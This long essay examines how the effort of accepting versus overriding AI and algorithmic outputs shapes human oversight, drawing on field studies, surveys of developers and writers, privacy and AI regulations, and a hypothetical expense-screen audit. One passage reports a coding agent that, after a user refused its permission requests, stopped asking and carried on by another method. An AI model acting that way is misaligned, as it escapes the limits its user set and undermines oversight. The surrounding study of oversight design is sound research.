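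*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could normally change a tool's decisions about which products to stock. Letting them do so reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants were experienced and knew the products well, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

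If most overrides make the outcome worse, a duty to explain them could improve decisions even if it only discouraged people from overriding. This is a serious argument for the rule in IPIC. It also means that a low override rate is not necessarily a sign of failure, since even the Polish rate of 0.58% might have been too high.

But the three studies measured the quality of overrides, and none tested a duty to justify them. The benefit of such a duty depends on which overrides it prevents. In the cost model, having to write a reason deters people who only slightly doubt the AI's output, but not those who are nearly certain it is wrong. That helps if confident people are usually right. This may not be true of some judges, because Angelova and colleagues found signs that the poor performers overreacted to striking events. A judge who remembers a terrible crime by someone like the defendant may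 feel very sure of her decision and could easily write a reason for it.

The risk is different for people who bear little of the loss. A Cigna doctor who had to write a paragraph to pay a claim would have had almost no personal reason to do it, however certain she was. In that situation, requiring a justification only for overrides discourages well-founded overrides as well as hasty ones.

### Where people knew more than the tool

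All three averages hide people or situations in which overriding was useful. The other 10% of judges in the bail study beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. If a duty to give reasons had halved every judge's overrides, most judges would have made better decisions, but this 10% would have made only half as many useful overrides.

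The merchants' changes raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on products whose sales were steady or falling. This makes sense if the tool relied on past sales. A part for a ten-year-old car has a long sales record, while a merchant may know that a part for a new model will soon be in demand because the first of those cars are coming out of warranty. The retailer could let merchants override freely on growing products and ask for a reason on the rest, which would be more precise than one rule for the whole catalogue.

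*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions by child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault, unnoticed at first, gave some families the wrong score. This accidentally created an unusually direct test of how workers responded to wrong scores when mistakes mattered.

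Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding required a supervisor's approval, a more demanding requirement than writing a reason. They had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. The study had no comparison group that could override without approval, so the requirement may still have stopped some good overrides. The study does show that people can remain selective when overriding takes more effort than accepting, provided they have their own evidence about the case.

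An IPIC official may or may not be in that position. An official who knows the migrant's file could notice that a recommendation relies on an outdated address, but one who sees only a name, a rule and two buttons would have to look for the evidence first and then fill in the reason box to override.

Whether an override counts as a mistake also depends on the goal used to judge it. Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia's criminal sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges often departed from the recommendations for young defendants, treating them more leniently. Youth predicts reoffending, so these overrides look bad if the only aim is to prevent crime. But many judges consider young people less blameworthy, which is a long-standing reason for a lighter sentence. A judge can therefore have a good reason to override the tool that has nothing to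 do with the accuracy of its prediction.

Hiring and stocking decisions have this problem to a lesser degree. A manager may hire an applicant rated yellow because she lives nearby and can cover shifts at short notice. Length of service wouldn't capture that benefit, and output per hour might not either. Profit is a more complete measure of what a retailer wants. Immigration enforcement has no comparable measure, because removing more people, removing the right people and treating everyone lawfully are different aims.

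### When one-sided reasons are defensible

Asking only people who override a tool to give reasons is easiest to defend where the tool has done better than overrides on an outcome that both the organisation and the people affected care about. The evidence has to come from the same kind of work. A result from call-centre hiring is weak evidence for decisions about asylum seekers, and even within one retailer, results differed between new and old products.

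It also matters which mistake the duty to give reasons guards against. In Kentucky, a judge had to explain departing from release, so the harsher decision required the written reason. When IPIC recommends enforcement action against someone, the official has to explain *not* taking it. A wrongful rejection may leave a case waiting, though the rules can presumably flag it again. A wrongful acceptance can start a process that ends in detention. If accepting causes the greater harm, an office that can require only one reason per case should require it for acceptance. The Home Office could reply that later staff still have to enter and review the action. How strong that reply is depends on whether they look at the evidence again or just assume that the official who accepted the recommendation has done so.

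A more innocent reason to require explanations for rejections is to repair the tool. If 40 officials write that a rule keeps selecting people who have already left the country, the office can fix the rule. Acceptances contain no such information. But a short list of causes with one free-text line would serve this purpose almost as well as a long explanation. The office would also have to read the answers, because a reason box that nobody reads is hard to describe as anything other than sludge.

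The request for a justification should ask for information the tool couldn't have had. The question "What fact about this case is missing from the recommendation?" suits the kind of override that helped the best judges and the hotline workers. It suits the Virginia judges less well, since they had the same facts as the tool but different aims, so the form also needs room for a reason of principle. Supervisors shouldn't treat the number of explanations as a measure of poor performance, or people who override will face blame as well as extra writing.

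Most of what an office needs to judge its own rule could come from ordinary records:

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rates before and after the duty began, by team | Whether the duty changed behaviour |
| A second review of random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations, by people who don't know the first decision | Whether staff reject the right ones |
| The written reasons, matched with those reviews | Whether the reasons contain facts that the tool lacked |
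| Time spent and files opened before each choice | Whether staff check before accepting |
| Caseloads, targets and how managers respond to rejections | Whether workload or blame explains the result better than effort |

The second record is the most important and probably the rarest. In its first reply to the information request, which the ICO reproduces, the Home Office said it checks its data and business rules every year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. That can uncover wrong data or a badly written rule. To find officials who accept without looking, the Home Office would also have to sample their decisions, including acceptances, which come with no explanation.

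A before-and-after comparison is weak because an office may change its targets or rules at the same time. It would be better to introduce the duty in a randomly chosen half of the teams and keep caseloads the same in both halves. If the teams that write reasons reject fewer suitable recommendations and just as many unsuitable ones, the duty is working as intended. If they reject fewer of both, the office has to weigh the mistakes prevented against those let through.

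The office could also add a few test cases with known errors. In most live systems this would be dangerous, because an official might approve one. IPIC may be an exception if, as the Home Office says, accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters it in the casework system. A supervisor could remove the test cases before that step and count how many officials had accepted.

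## What users say about accepting and overriding: interviews and surveys

Acceptance counts don't show why people accept AI outputs, so several researchers have asked users. Users often mention effort, but they mostly mean the effort of reading an output or producing something better, and hardly any complain that the reject button is harder to press.

### Writers who judge instead of composing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in Britain and the United States about a text they had just written with AI. Participants wrote their opinions on how social media affects society in an editor that suggested a continuation when they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had set the model to be either positive or critical about social media, but told participants only afterwards.

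Each participant then watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared or the participant responded to one, and asked what the participant had been thinking. A replay helps people remember, but they can still make up a reason after the fact.

Participants gave four main reasons for accepting suggestions:

- They agreed with the content.
- They liked the wording.
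- Judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one.
- They saw the suggestion as a starting point that they could change later.

Most users said they accepted suggestions mainly because they broadly agreed with them, but some applied a loose standard of agreement. One accepted suggestions because they didn't contradict what he was going to say. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong".

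Effort may be why writers accepted suggestions by such a low standard. A writer could easily reject a suggestion by typing something else, but she then had to finish the sentence herself. "It takes more effort for me to come up with it myself", one participant said. A writer who doesn't already have a sentence in mind has nothing to compare the suggestion with, so she may ask only whether it is acceptable. Agreement and effort are therefore not really rival explanations, and counting how many people mention each would probably understate effort.

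The other two reasons are less about effort. One is trust. A participant said he had started to believe the text because its vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic. The other is that people accepted text because they knew they could change it. The people who used a statistical model more readily once they could adjust its predictions seem to have had a similar reason.

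Participants also rejected suggestions, usually because they disagreed, wanted to use their own voice or found the text unoriginal. One found the suggestions themselves a source of friction, so he typed quickly to give the AI no time to make any.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for directly accepted text. Some of this correlation may arise because the model based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But if suggestions do change what people write next, they can influence someone who rejects them all, and making rejection easier wouldn't prevent that.

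### Students who accept everything

Some students say they accept AI suggestions without judging them. Tao and colleagues cite two studies of students who used AI for academic English. In a case study by Du and Chen (2026) at a private language institute in China, students revising with ChatGPT reported mechanically clicking "accept, accept". In a survey of 156 students in Pakistan by Mujeeb and colleagues (2026), 35% said they accepted AI suggestions without critical evaluation.

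That is close to the share of American students who accepted all eight suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons, but the two figures measure different things. The Pakistani students were describing a habit, which some may have been reluctant to admit. The American students made one set of choices, and some who accepted all eight suggestions may have read them first.

Neither report of uncritical acceptance shows that effort was the cause. Both concern students writing in English as a foreign or second language, who may reasonably assume that the software's English is better than theirs. A student who can't tell whether "in the long term" is better than "on the long term" gains little from a separate button for each correction. To check, she would have to learn the rule or ask a teacher, so accepting may well be her best choice.

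Other students say they often override AI output. AM 920 The Answer's *College students are writing with AI* describes a pilot study in which students rarely accepted AI text without editing it, and some rejected suggestions altogether. One explained that the AI rewrote his prompts and he then rewrote its output, which let him claim authorship. Wanting to claim authorship is a reason to override even output that contains no mistake. These accounts also suggest that asking an AI for paragraphs may lead to different habits from asking it to correct a finished essay.

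### What makes developers stop reading

Permission prompts are a simpler case because users can answer them without writing anything. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default.

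The interviewees gave several reasons for reading less:

- **Familiarity.** One had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and he "stopped caring". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.
- **Volume.** One said there was no way he could go through all the requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.
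- **Safe surroundings.** Three paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox or another controlled environment.
- **Deadlines.** One described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. He generated the code, tested it and shipped it.

All of these reasons concern the effort or value of reading, not the effort of refusing. Some justify reading less better than others. A sandbox limits the damage from approving a bad command. A deadline makes the programmer's time more valuable without making any command safer, so someone who stops reading under pressure is taking a larger risk than usual.

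Practitioners still said they were selective. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This saves effort efficiently only if people can recognise a risky request at a glance. They may miss one, because 31.8% said they focused on the file name and 25.2% on the command or title, and a harmless-looking command can run a dangerous file.

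Refusing may also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits he had tried to set. If an agent responds to a refusal only by trying another method, the user has less reason to read the next request closely.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of a stable preference. If a tool learns from past approvals, a programmer who clicks "allow" 40 times on a busy afternoon could train it to stop prompting her, even though she never decided she wanted that.

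### When rewriting would take too long

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people accept work because overriding it is laborious. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and half agreed that they sometimes approved AI-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The sample excludes almost two thirds of the submissions, which were discarded as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect.

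The wording probably makes effort look more important than it is. The statement combines a behaviour with a reason for it, so developers who approve code they don't understand because the tests pass, or because a colleague will review it, can't answer accurately. Some of them may have agreed anyway. A better questionnaire would first ask whether people approve such code, and then let them choose among several reasons.

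Still, the answer fits others in the two surveys:

| What respondents reported | Share | Effort they were avoiding | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming permission requests | 33.6% | Checking | Salerno and colleagues |
| Cutting short or skipping the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% | Checking | Salerno and colleagues |
| Approving code they don't fully understand because rewriting takes too long | 50% | Producing an alternative | Wu and colleagues |
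| Working without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task | 38% | Correcting the agent | Wu and colleagues |

The last row affects how to read acceptance rates. If developers do the tasks themselves when they expect to correct the agent a lot, the agent gets the tasks where they expect to accept its work. The effort of correcting can then raise the acceptance rate without making anyone accept a bad output.

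Developers who found it more demanding to handle approval requests, or to monitor agents while doing other work, were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.24), and causation could run in either direction, since not understanding the code may make the agent harder to supervise.

Checking was the larger complaint. Among the respondents, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload. That saving may depend partly on not checking everything.

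Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. More reliable work came up in 66% of the 175 usable answers, a clearer view of what the agent was doing in 35%, and firmer limits in 34%. Ways to contain or reverse mistakes, such as rollback, came up in only 19%. Easier undoing would most directly reduce the effort of overriding an agent, so most developers don't seem to see that effort as the main obstacle. They may also take undo for granted because they already use software that keeps old versions of their code.

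### Watching the agent instead of its requests

Developers can supervise an agent by following its work and interrupting when something looks wrong, even if they don't read its requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Wu and colleagues found that 57% watched the output and intervened when necessary, while 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review.

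People who watch the agent may read its requests less closely. Wu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and a hypothesis for future research, but they haven't shown it. The shares of 57% and 64% mean that at least a fifth of developers must do both, but that overlap would exist even if the two habits were unrelated.

If people do make this trade, it could be sensible. Suppose that one request in 100 deserves a refusal and that reading each one properly takes ten seconds. A programmer then spends about 17 minutes reading for every bad request she could catch. In that time, she might instead notice that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of the program, which she could easily miss when reading requests because each command looks reasonable by itself. The reasons developers gave for intervening are consistent with this. Of the developers, 65% had stepped in because the agent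 misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Watching an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions when the damage is immediate. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a bad redesign and restore the old files, but she can't interrupt a command that deletes a customer database in half a second. Replacing most approvals with watching therefore makes most sense when the agent works in a sandbox or every change is reversible, and when a few dangerous actions still need approval.

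Developers don't appear to make the trade that carefully. Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they added safeguards to compensate. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

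Developers who were careful in one task weren't reliably careful in another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that wasn't significant. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, this is another case of people checking more when checking is easier, although the survey can't rule out that some other difference between the groups explains the result.

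### How far to believe the stated reasons

People can report that reading 50 requests is exhausting, but they are less likely to notice that a suggestion has changed what they were going to say. The writers in *Reactive Writers* felt in full control, and several recognised a change of direction only while watching the replay or talking about it. People's own ratings also did not predict who kept the default light bulbs, so someone who doesn't mention a default may still have followed it.

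Answers about attention are also inconsistent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. While 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Most people would rather describe themselves as careful, so surveys probably undercount those who skim or approve by default.

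Even an honest answer can be ambiguous. "It was good enough" may mean that a clerk checked a draft and found only a clumsy phrase, or that she didn't want to look any further. Tao and colleagues had this difficulty interpreting answers from students who rejected suggestions as unnecessary. One student explained that a national dataset might make the study more general but was too much for a short proposal. Others wrote only that they didn't need the suggestion, which could be an equally careful judgement or just something to write in the answer box. Some students who accepted a flawed suggestion repeated the benefits the AI had claimed for it, so their stated reason may have come from the output.

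Reports of thinking less have the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Misplaced confidence may have made them careless, or they may have learned which tasks the tool handles well and saved their thinking for the rest.

Interviewers could separate these meanings by asking about outputs with known flaws. For example, they could plant a wrong date in a draft, replay the session to each person who accepted the draft, and ask whether they had checked the date. They could then ask those who noticed the mistake whether they left it because fixing it was too much trouble.

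## Laws and audits that compare the effort of two choices

Surveys can't establish how much the effort of overriding an AI output matters, but anyone can measure that effort. Under privacy and consumer laws in Europe and the United States, some regulators already compare how hard it is to say yes with how hard it is to say no or to change one's mind later.

### Consent, cookies and subscriptions

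The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. When a company relies on a person's consent to use their data, Article 7(3) gives that person the right to withdraw it and states: "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." The UK GDPR contains the same sentence. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a music festival that collects consent with one click but requires a call to a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. The call is free, but the festival still breaks the rule because phoning takes more effort than clicking.

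In January 2022, French regulators announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let people accept cookies with one click but required several clicks to refuse them.

California requires "symmetry in choice" under privacy regulations in force since March 2023. The path to a more privacy-protective option can't be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. For a request to stop the sale of personal data, steps are counted from the click on the "do not sell" link to the completed request. A cookie banner can comply by offering "Accept All" and "Decline All", but not by offering "Accept All" and "Preferences". In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because refusing advertising cookies on its website took two steps and accepting them took one.

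The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to extend the principle to subscriptions. Its click-to-cancel rule, announced in October 2024, required a way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use" as the sign-up method. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with most of it. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which is required for rules that would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court ruled on these procedural grounds, so the FTC can try again.

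The FTC can still sue under a 2010 law that requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In its case against Amazon, it said cancelling a Prime membership involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options, whereas customers could join with one or two clicks. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025.

Each of these rules limits the effort of only one choice relative to the other. A company may make withdrawing consent easier than giving it, and a Californian business may make opting out easier than opting in. A similar rule for AI tools would stop employers from making it harder to override an output than to accept it, but would let them make accepting harder.

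Equal effort is a sensible test for cookies because only the user knows whether she wants them, so the regulator just has to keep the company from biasing her choice. But an AI output is often right or wrong regardless of what the reviewer prefers, and someone else may bear the loss from a bad decision. Overriding an output may also take more work than refusing a cookie because the reviewer may have to produce a replacement.

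### What the rules on human oversight require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

The article sets no limit on how much work an override may take. A system that puts the override behind ten screens still lets people use it. A regulator could argue that such a system fails the article's general standard that people can oversee it "effectively", but that would be an interpretation rather than an explicit rule.

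No one will be able to test that argument for some time. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

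In one case, the EU AI Act requires more effort to accept an AI output than to reject it. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another bodily trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Rejecting a match doesn't require a second person. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule.

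One set of California regulations includes both a rule on symmetry in choice and rules on automated decisions, but doesn't connect them. The rules on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, don't apply if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The symmetry rule protects consumers who make privacy choices, and doesn't cover the screen the reviewer uses.

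Britain also bases its rules on whether a person is involved. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what would count as meaningful. Reviewers should

- assess the decision while they can still change it
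- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic and limitations
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

They should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how they were involved. But none of the criteria compares the effort of agreeing with the effort of disagreeing. A screen like the one for IPIC, which asks for a reason only when officials reject a recommendation, wouldn't clearly fail any of them.

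In 2019 the ICO came closer to the question of effort. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident they won't suffer for overriding the system. The ICO also wanted regular reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

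The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions after someone challenges them, because frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system. This count leaves out everyone who received a wrong decision and didn't challenge it.

Organisations have an incentive to claim that a person is involved in a decision, because this keeps it outside the rules on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead of ADM. It also cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show whether the checks caught any errors. The ICO's *Meaningful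 human involvement* reports that participants at an ICO roundtable found it hard to ensure and demonstrate that human involvement wasn't tokenistic. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the draft guidance for covering only decisions without meaningful human involvement, an area it calls "extremely narrow".

The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said a final text was expected later in the year. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming, as did the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* later that month. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow.

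On 8 October 2026 the ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations in the meantime to assess human involvement across an agent's whole workflow, so one approval in a long chain of machine decisions may not be enough. The ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps may add "friction" but thinks they may be necessary. It is concerned with whether people know what the agent is doing, rather than how hard it is to refuse.

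The call for evidence closed on 20 November and hasn't yet produced any rules. Four days later, Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the call would inform guidance due in spring 2027. He also advised consumers to look for settings that control when an agent needs approval, and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. This advice is useful for "don't ask again" buttons, but it relies on users to find the settings and check the permissions.

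### How a sludge audit works

An employer can compare the two efforts even if no law requires it. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) proposes that organisations regularly list the burdens they impose on people and decide which to reduce. He recommends that they remove pointless existing burdens, choose the least burdensome way to achieve each aim, and keep a burden only if its benefits justify it. An organisation that can't put a price on the benefits can at least ask whether a large burden serves a significant purpose.

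The calculations can be simple, but the units matter. Sunstein estimates the benefit of a faster airport security programme by assuming that five million people use it four times a year and save 20 minutes each time. He calculates a saving of 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. The correct total is 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth $180 million at his rate of $27 an hour.

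His definition of sludge is also too narrow for an AI screen, because it leaves out designs that make a harmful option too easy. An auditor who looked only for obstacles could find the forms required to override an output but miss an Accept button that lets people approve 50 outputs unread. Auditors therefore need to time both accepting and overriding.

An experiment by Tasoff and Letzler on mail-in rebates, described by Sunstein, shows why it helps to test changes separately. Customers put their chance of sending in the form at about 80%, but only 31% did. The researchers tried three remedies on different groups. Telling customers how few people redeemed such rebates didn't help, and neither did sending two reminders. Removing the need to print and sign a page raised redemption to about 54%. Forgetting a rebate is different from misjudging an AI output, but the result is a reason to doubt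 that warning reviewers about automation bias will do much by itself.

For an AI screen, an audit could follow these steps:

1. Follow each path from the moment the output appears until the choice is final.
2. Count the steps, seconds, required fields, sign-offs and time limits on each path, using ordinary staff rather than the designers.
3. Time the checking separately.
4. Plant known errors among sound outputs and record how often people override each kind.
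5. Change one cost at a time for randomly chosen staff, and measure again.

### An audit of an expense-approval screen

Suppose that a firm's AI tool reads expense claims and recommends how much to pay. The firm has 200 managers, each of whom handles about 100 claims a month. An auditor times both paths:

| Cost | Accept the amount | Override it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 6 |
| Median time | 3 seconds | 150 seconds |
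| Required fields | None | Correct amount, category, written reason |
| Sign-offs | None | One, from the finance team |
| Time limit for changing the choice | 6 pm that day | 14 days |

Opening the receipt takes another 20 seconds on either path. A manager can accept without opening it, but usually has to open it to find the right amount when overriding.

The auditor then adds ten test claims to each manager's work over a month. Five have recommendations with errors, such as counting a hotel bill twice or treating dollars as pounds, and five have correct recommendations. The finance team removes all ten claims before any money goes out.

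Forty managers keep the current screen, and each of four other groups of 40 gets one change. Every version therefore produces 200 decisions about flawed amounts and 200 about sound ones. The results might look like this:

| Version of the screen | Flawed amounts overridden | Sound amounts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 4% |
| No finance sign-off | 35% | 5% |
| No written reason for overriding | 36% | 9% |
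| Written reason for accepting as well | 38% | 4% |
| Receipt shown beside the amount | 55% | 4% |

With samples of this size, a difference of less than about nine points in the first column could easily be due to chance. The margin is probably wider, because decisions by the same manager tend to be alike. Showing the receipt was the only thing that clearly helped managers catch errors, and it did so by making checking easier.

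Because errors are rare, removing the written reason could lead to far more needless changes than prevented wrong payments. If 3% of the firm's 20,000 monthly claims have a wrong recommendation, 600 recommended amounts are wrong and 19,400 are right. Catching another 6% of the wrong amounts would stop 36 wrong payments, while overriding another 5% of the right ones would create 970 needless changes. Either difference could be due to chance, so the firm would want to repeat the test before removing the reason box.

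The auditor can also put a price on each change. Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm £60 and a manager's time costs £40 an hour. Showing the receipt would catch 150 more errors a month, saving £9,000. Even if every manager spent five more seconds on each claim, the extra time would cost about £1,100.

If the eight-point difference is real, requiring a reason for accepting would catch 48 more errors, worth about £2,900. But if each reason took 30 seconds, managers would spend 158 hours a month explaining roughly 19,000 acceptances, at a cost of £6,300. The receipt is the better choice on these invented figures, but another firm could get the opposite result and would have to test both to find out.

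### Equal clicks and equal scrutiny

The expense screen illustrates a serious objection to any rule that requires equal effort. Even when each button takes one click, the manager can press either without reading anything, and item-by-item choices hardly changed how many students accepted everything. A parity rule could remove extra fields and sign-offs, but the manager would still have to find the right amount.

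A rule requiring equal effort for both choices could also add paperwork. A firm could comply by no longer asking for a reason to override, or by also asking for a reason to accept. A cautious legal department might prefer the second option because it leaves a written record of every decision. Managers would soon be pasting "matches receipt" into thousands of boxes, which would make their decisions look more careful than they were.

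In Britain, an expensive rule might lead firms to remove the reviewer. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that the 2025 Act allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before. A firm could then let the software decide and have staff review only the decisions that people contest. Whether this would be worse depends on how many errors the reviewers had been catching, which most firms probably don't know.

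An audit can measure decisions as well as steps. Instead of requiring that accepting and overriding take the same number of clicks, a regulator could ask how often reviewers override planted errors and how often they needlessly change sound outputs. If reviewers catch most errors and leave sound outputs alone, a longer override path may be harmless. If they miss most errors, the step count helps show where to look for the cause, and auditors can test that suspected cause by changing one source of effort at a time.

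Planting errors is a better test than parity, but firms could still game it by making the errors so obvious that anyone would catch them, or staff could learn to recognise the test cases. Somebody outside the team that runs the tool should therefore choose the errors, preferably by copying mistakes the tool has made. Planted errors are also less useful for questions without an agreed answer, such as how much mercy a young defendant deserves, than for facts such as the date of birth in a bail file.

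An organisation that measures the problem won't always fix it. Sunstein recognises that a firm may find that sludge serves its interests. An insurer that saves money when its doctors approve denials without reading them would have little reason to act on an audit that only its own managers see. In such cases, a regulator or the people who bear the losses would need to see the results too.
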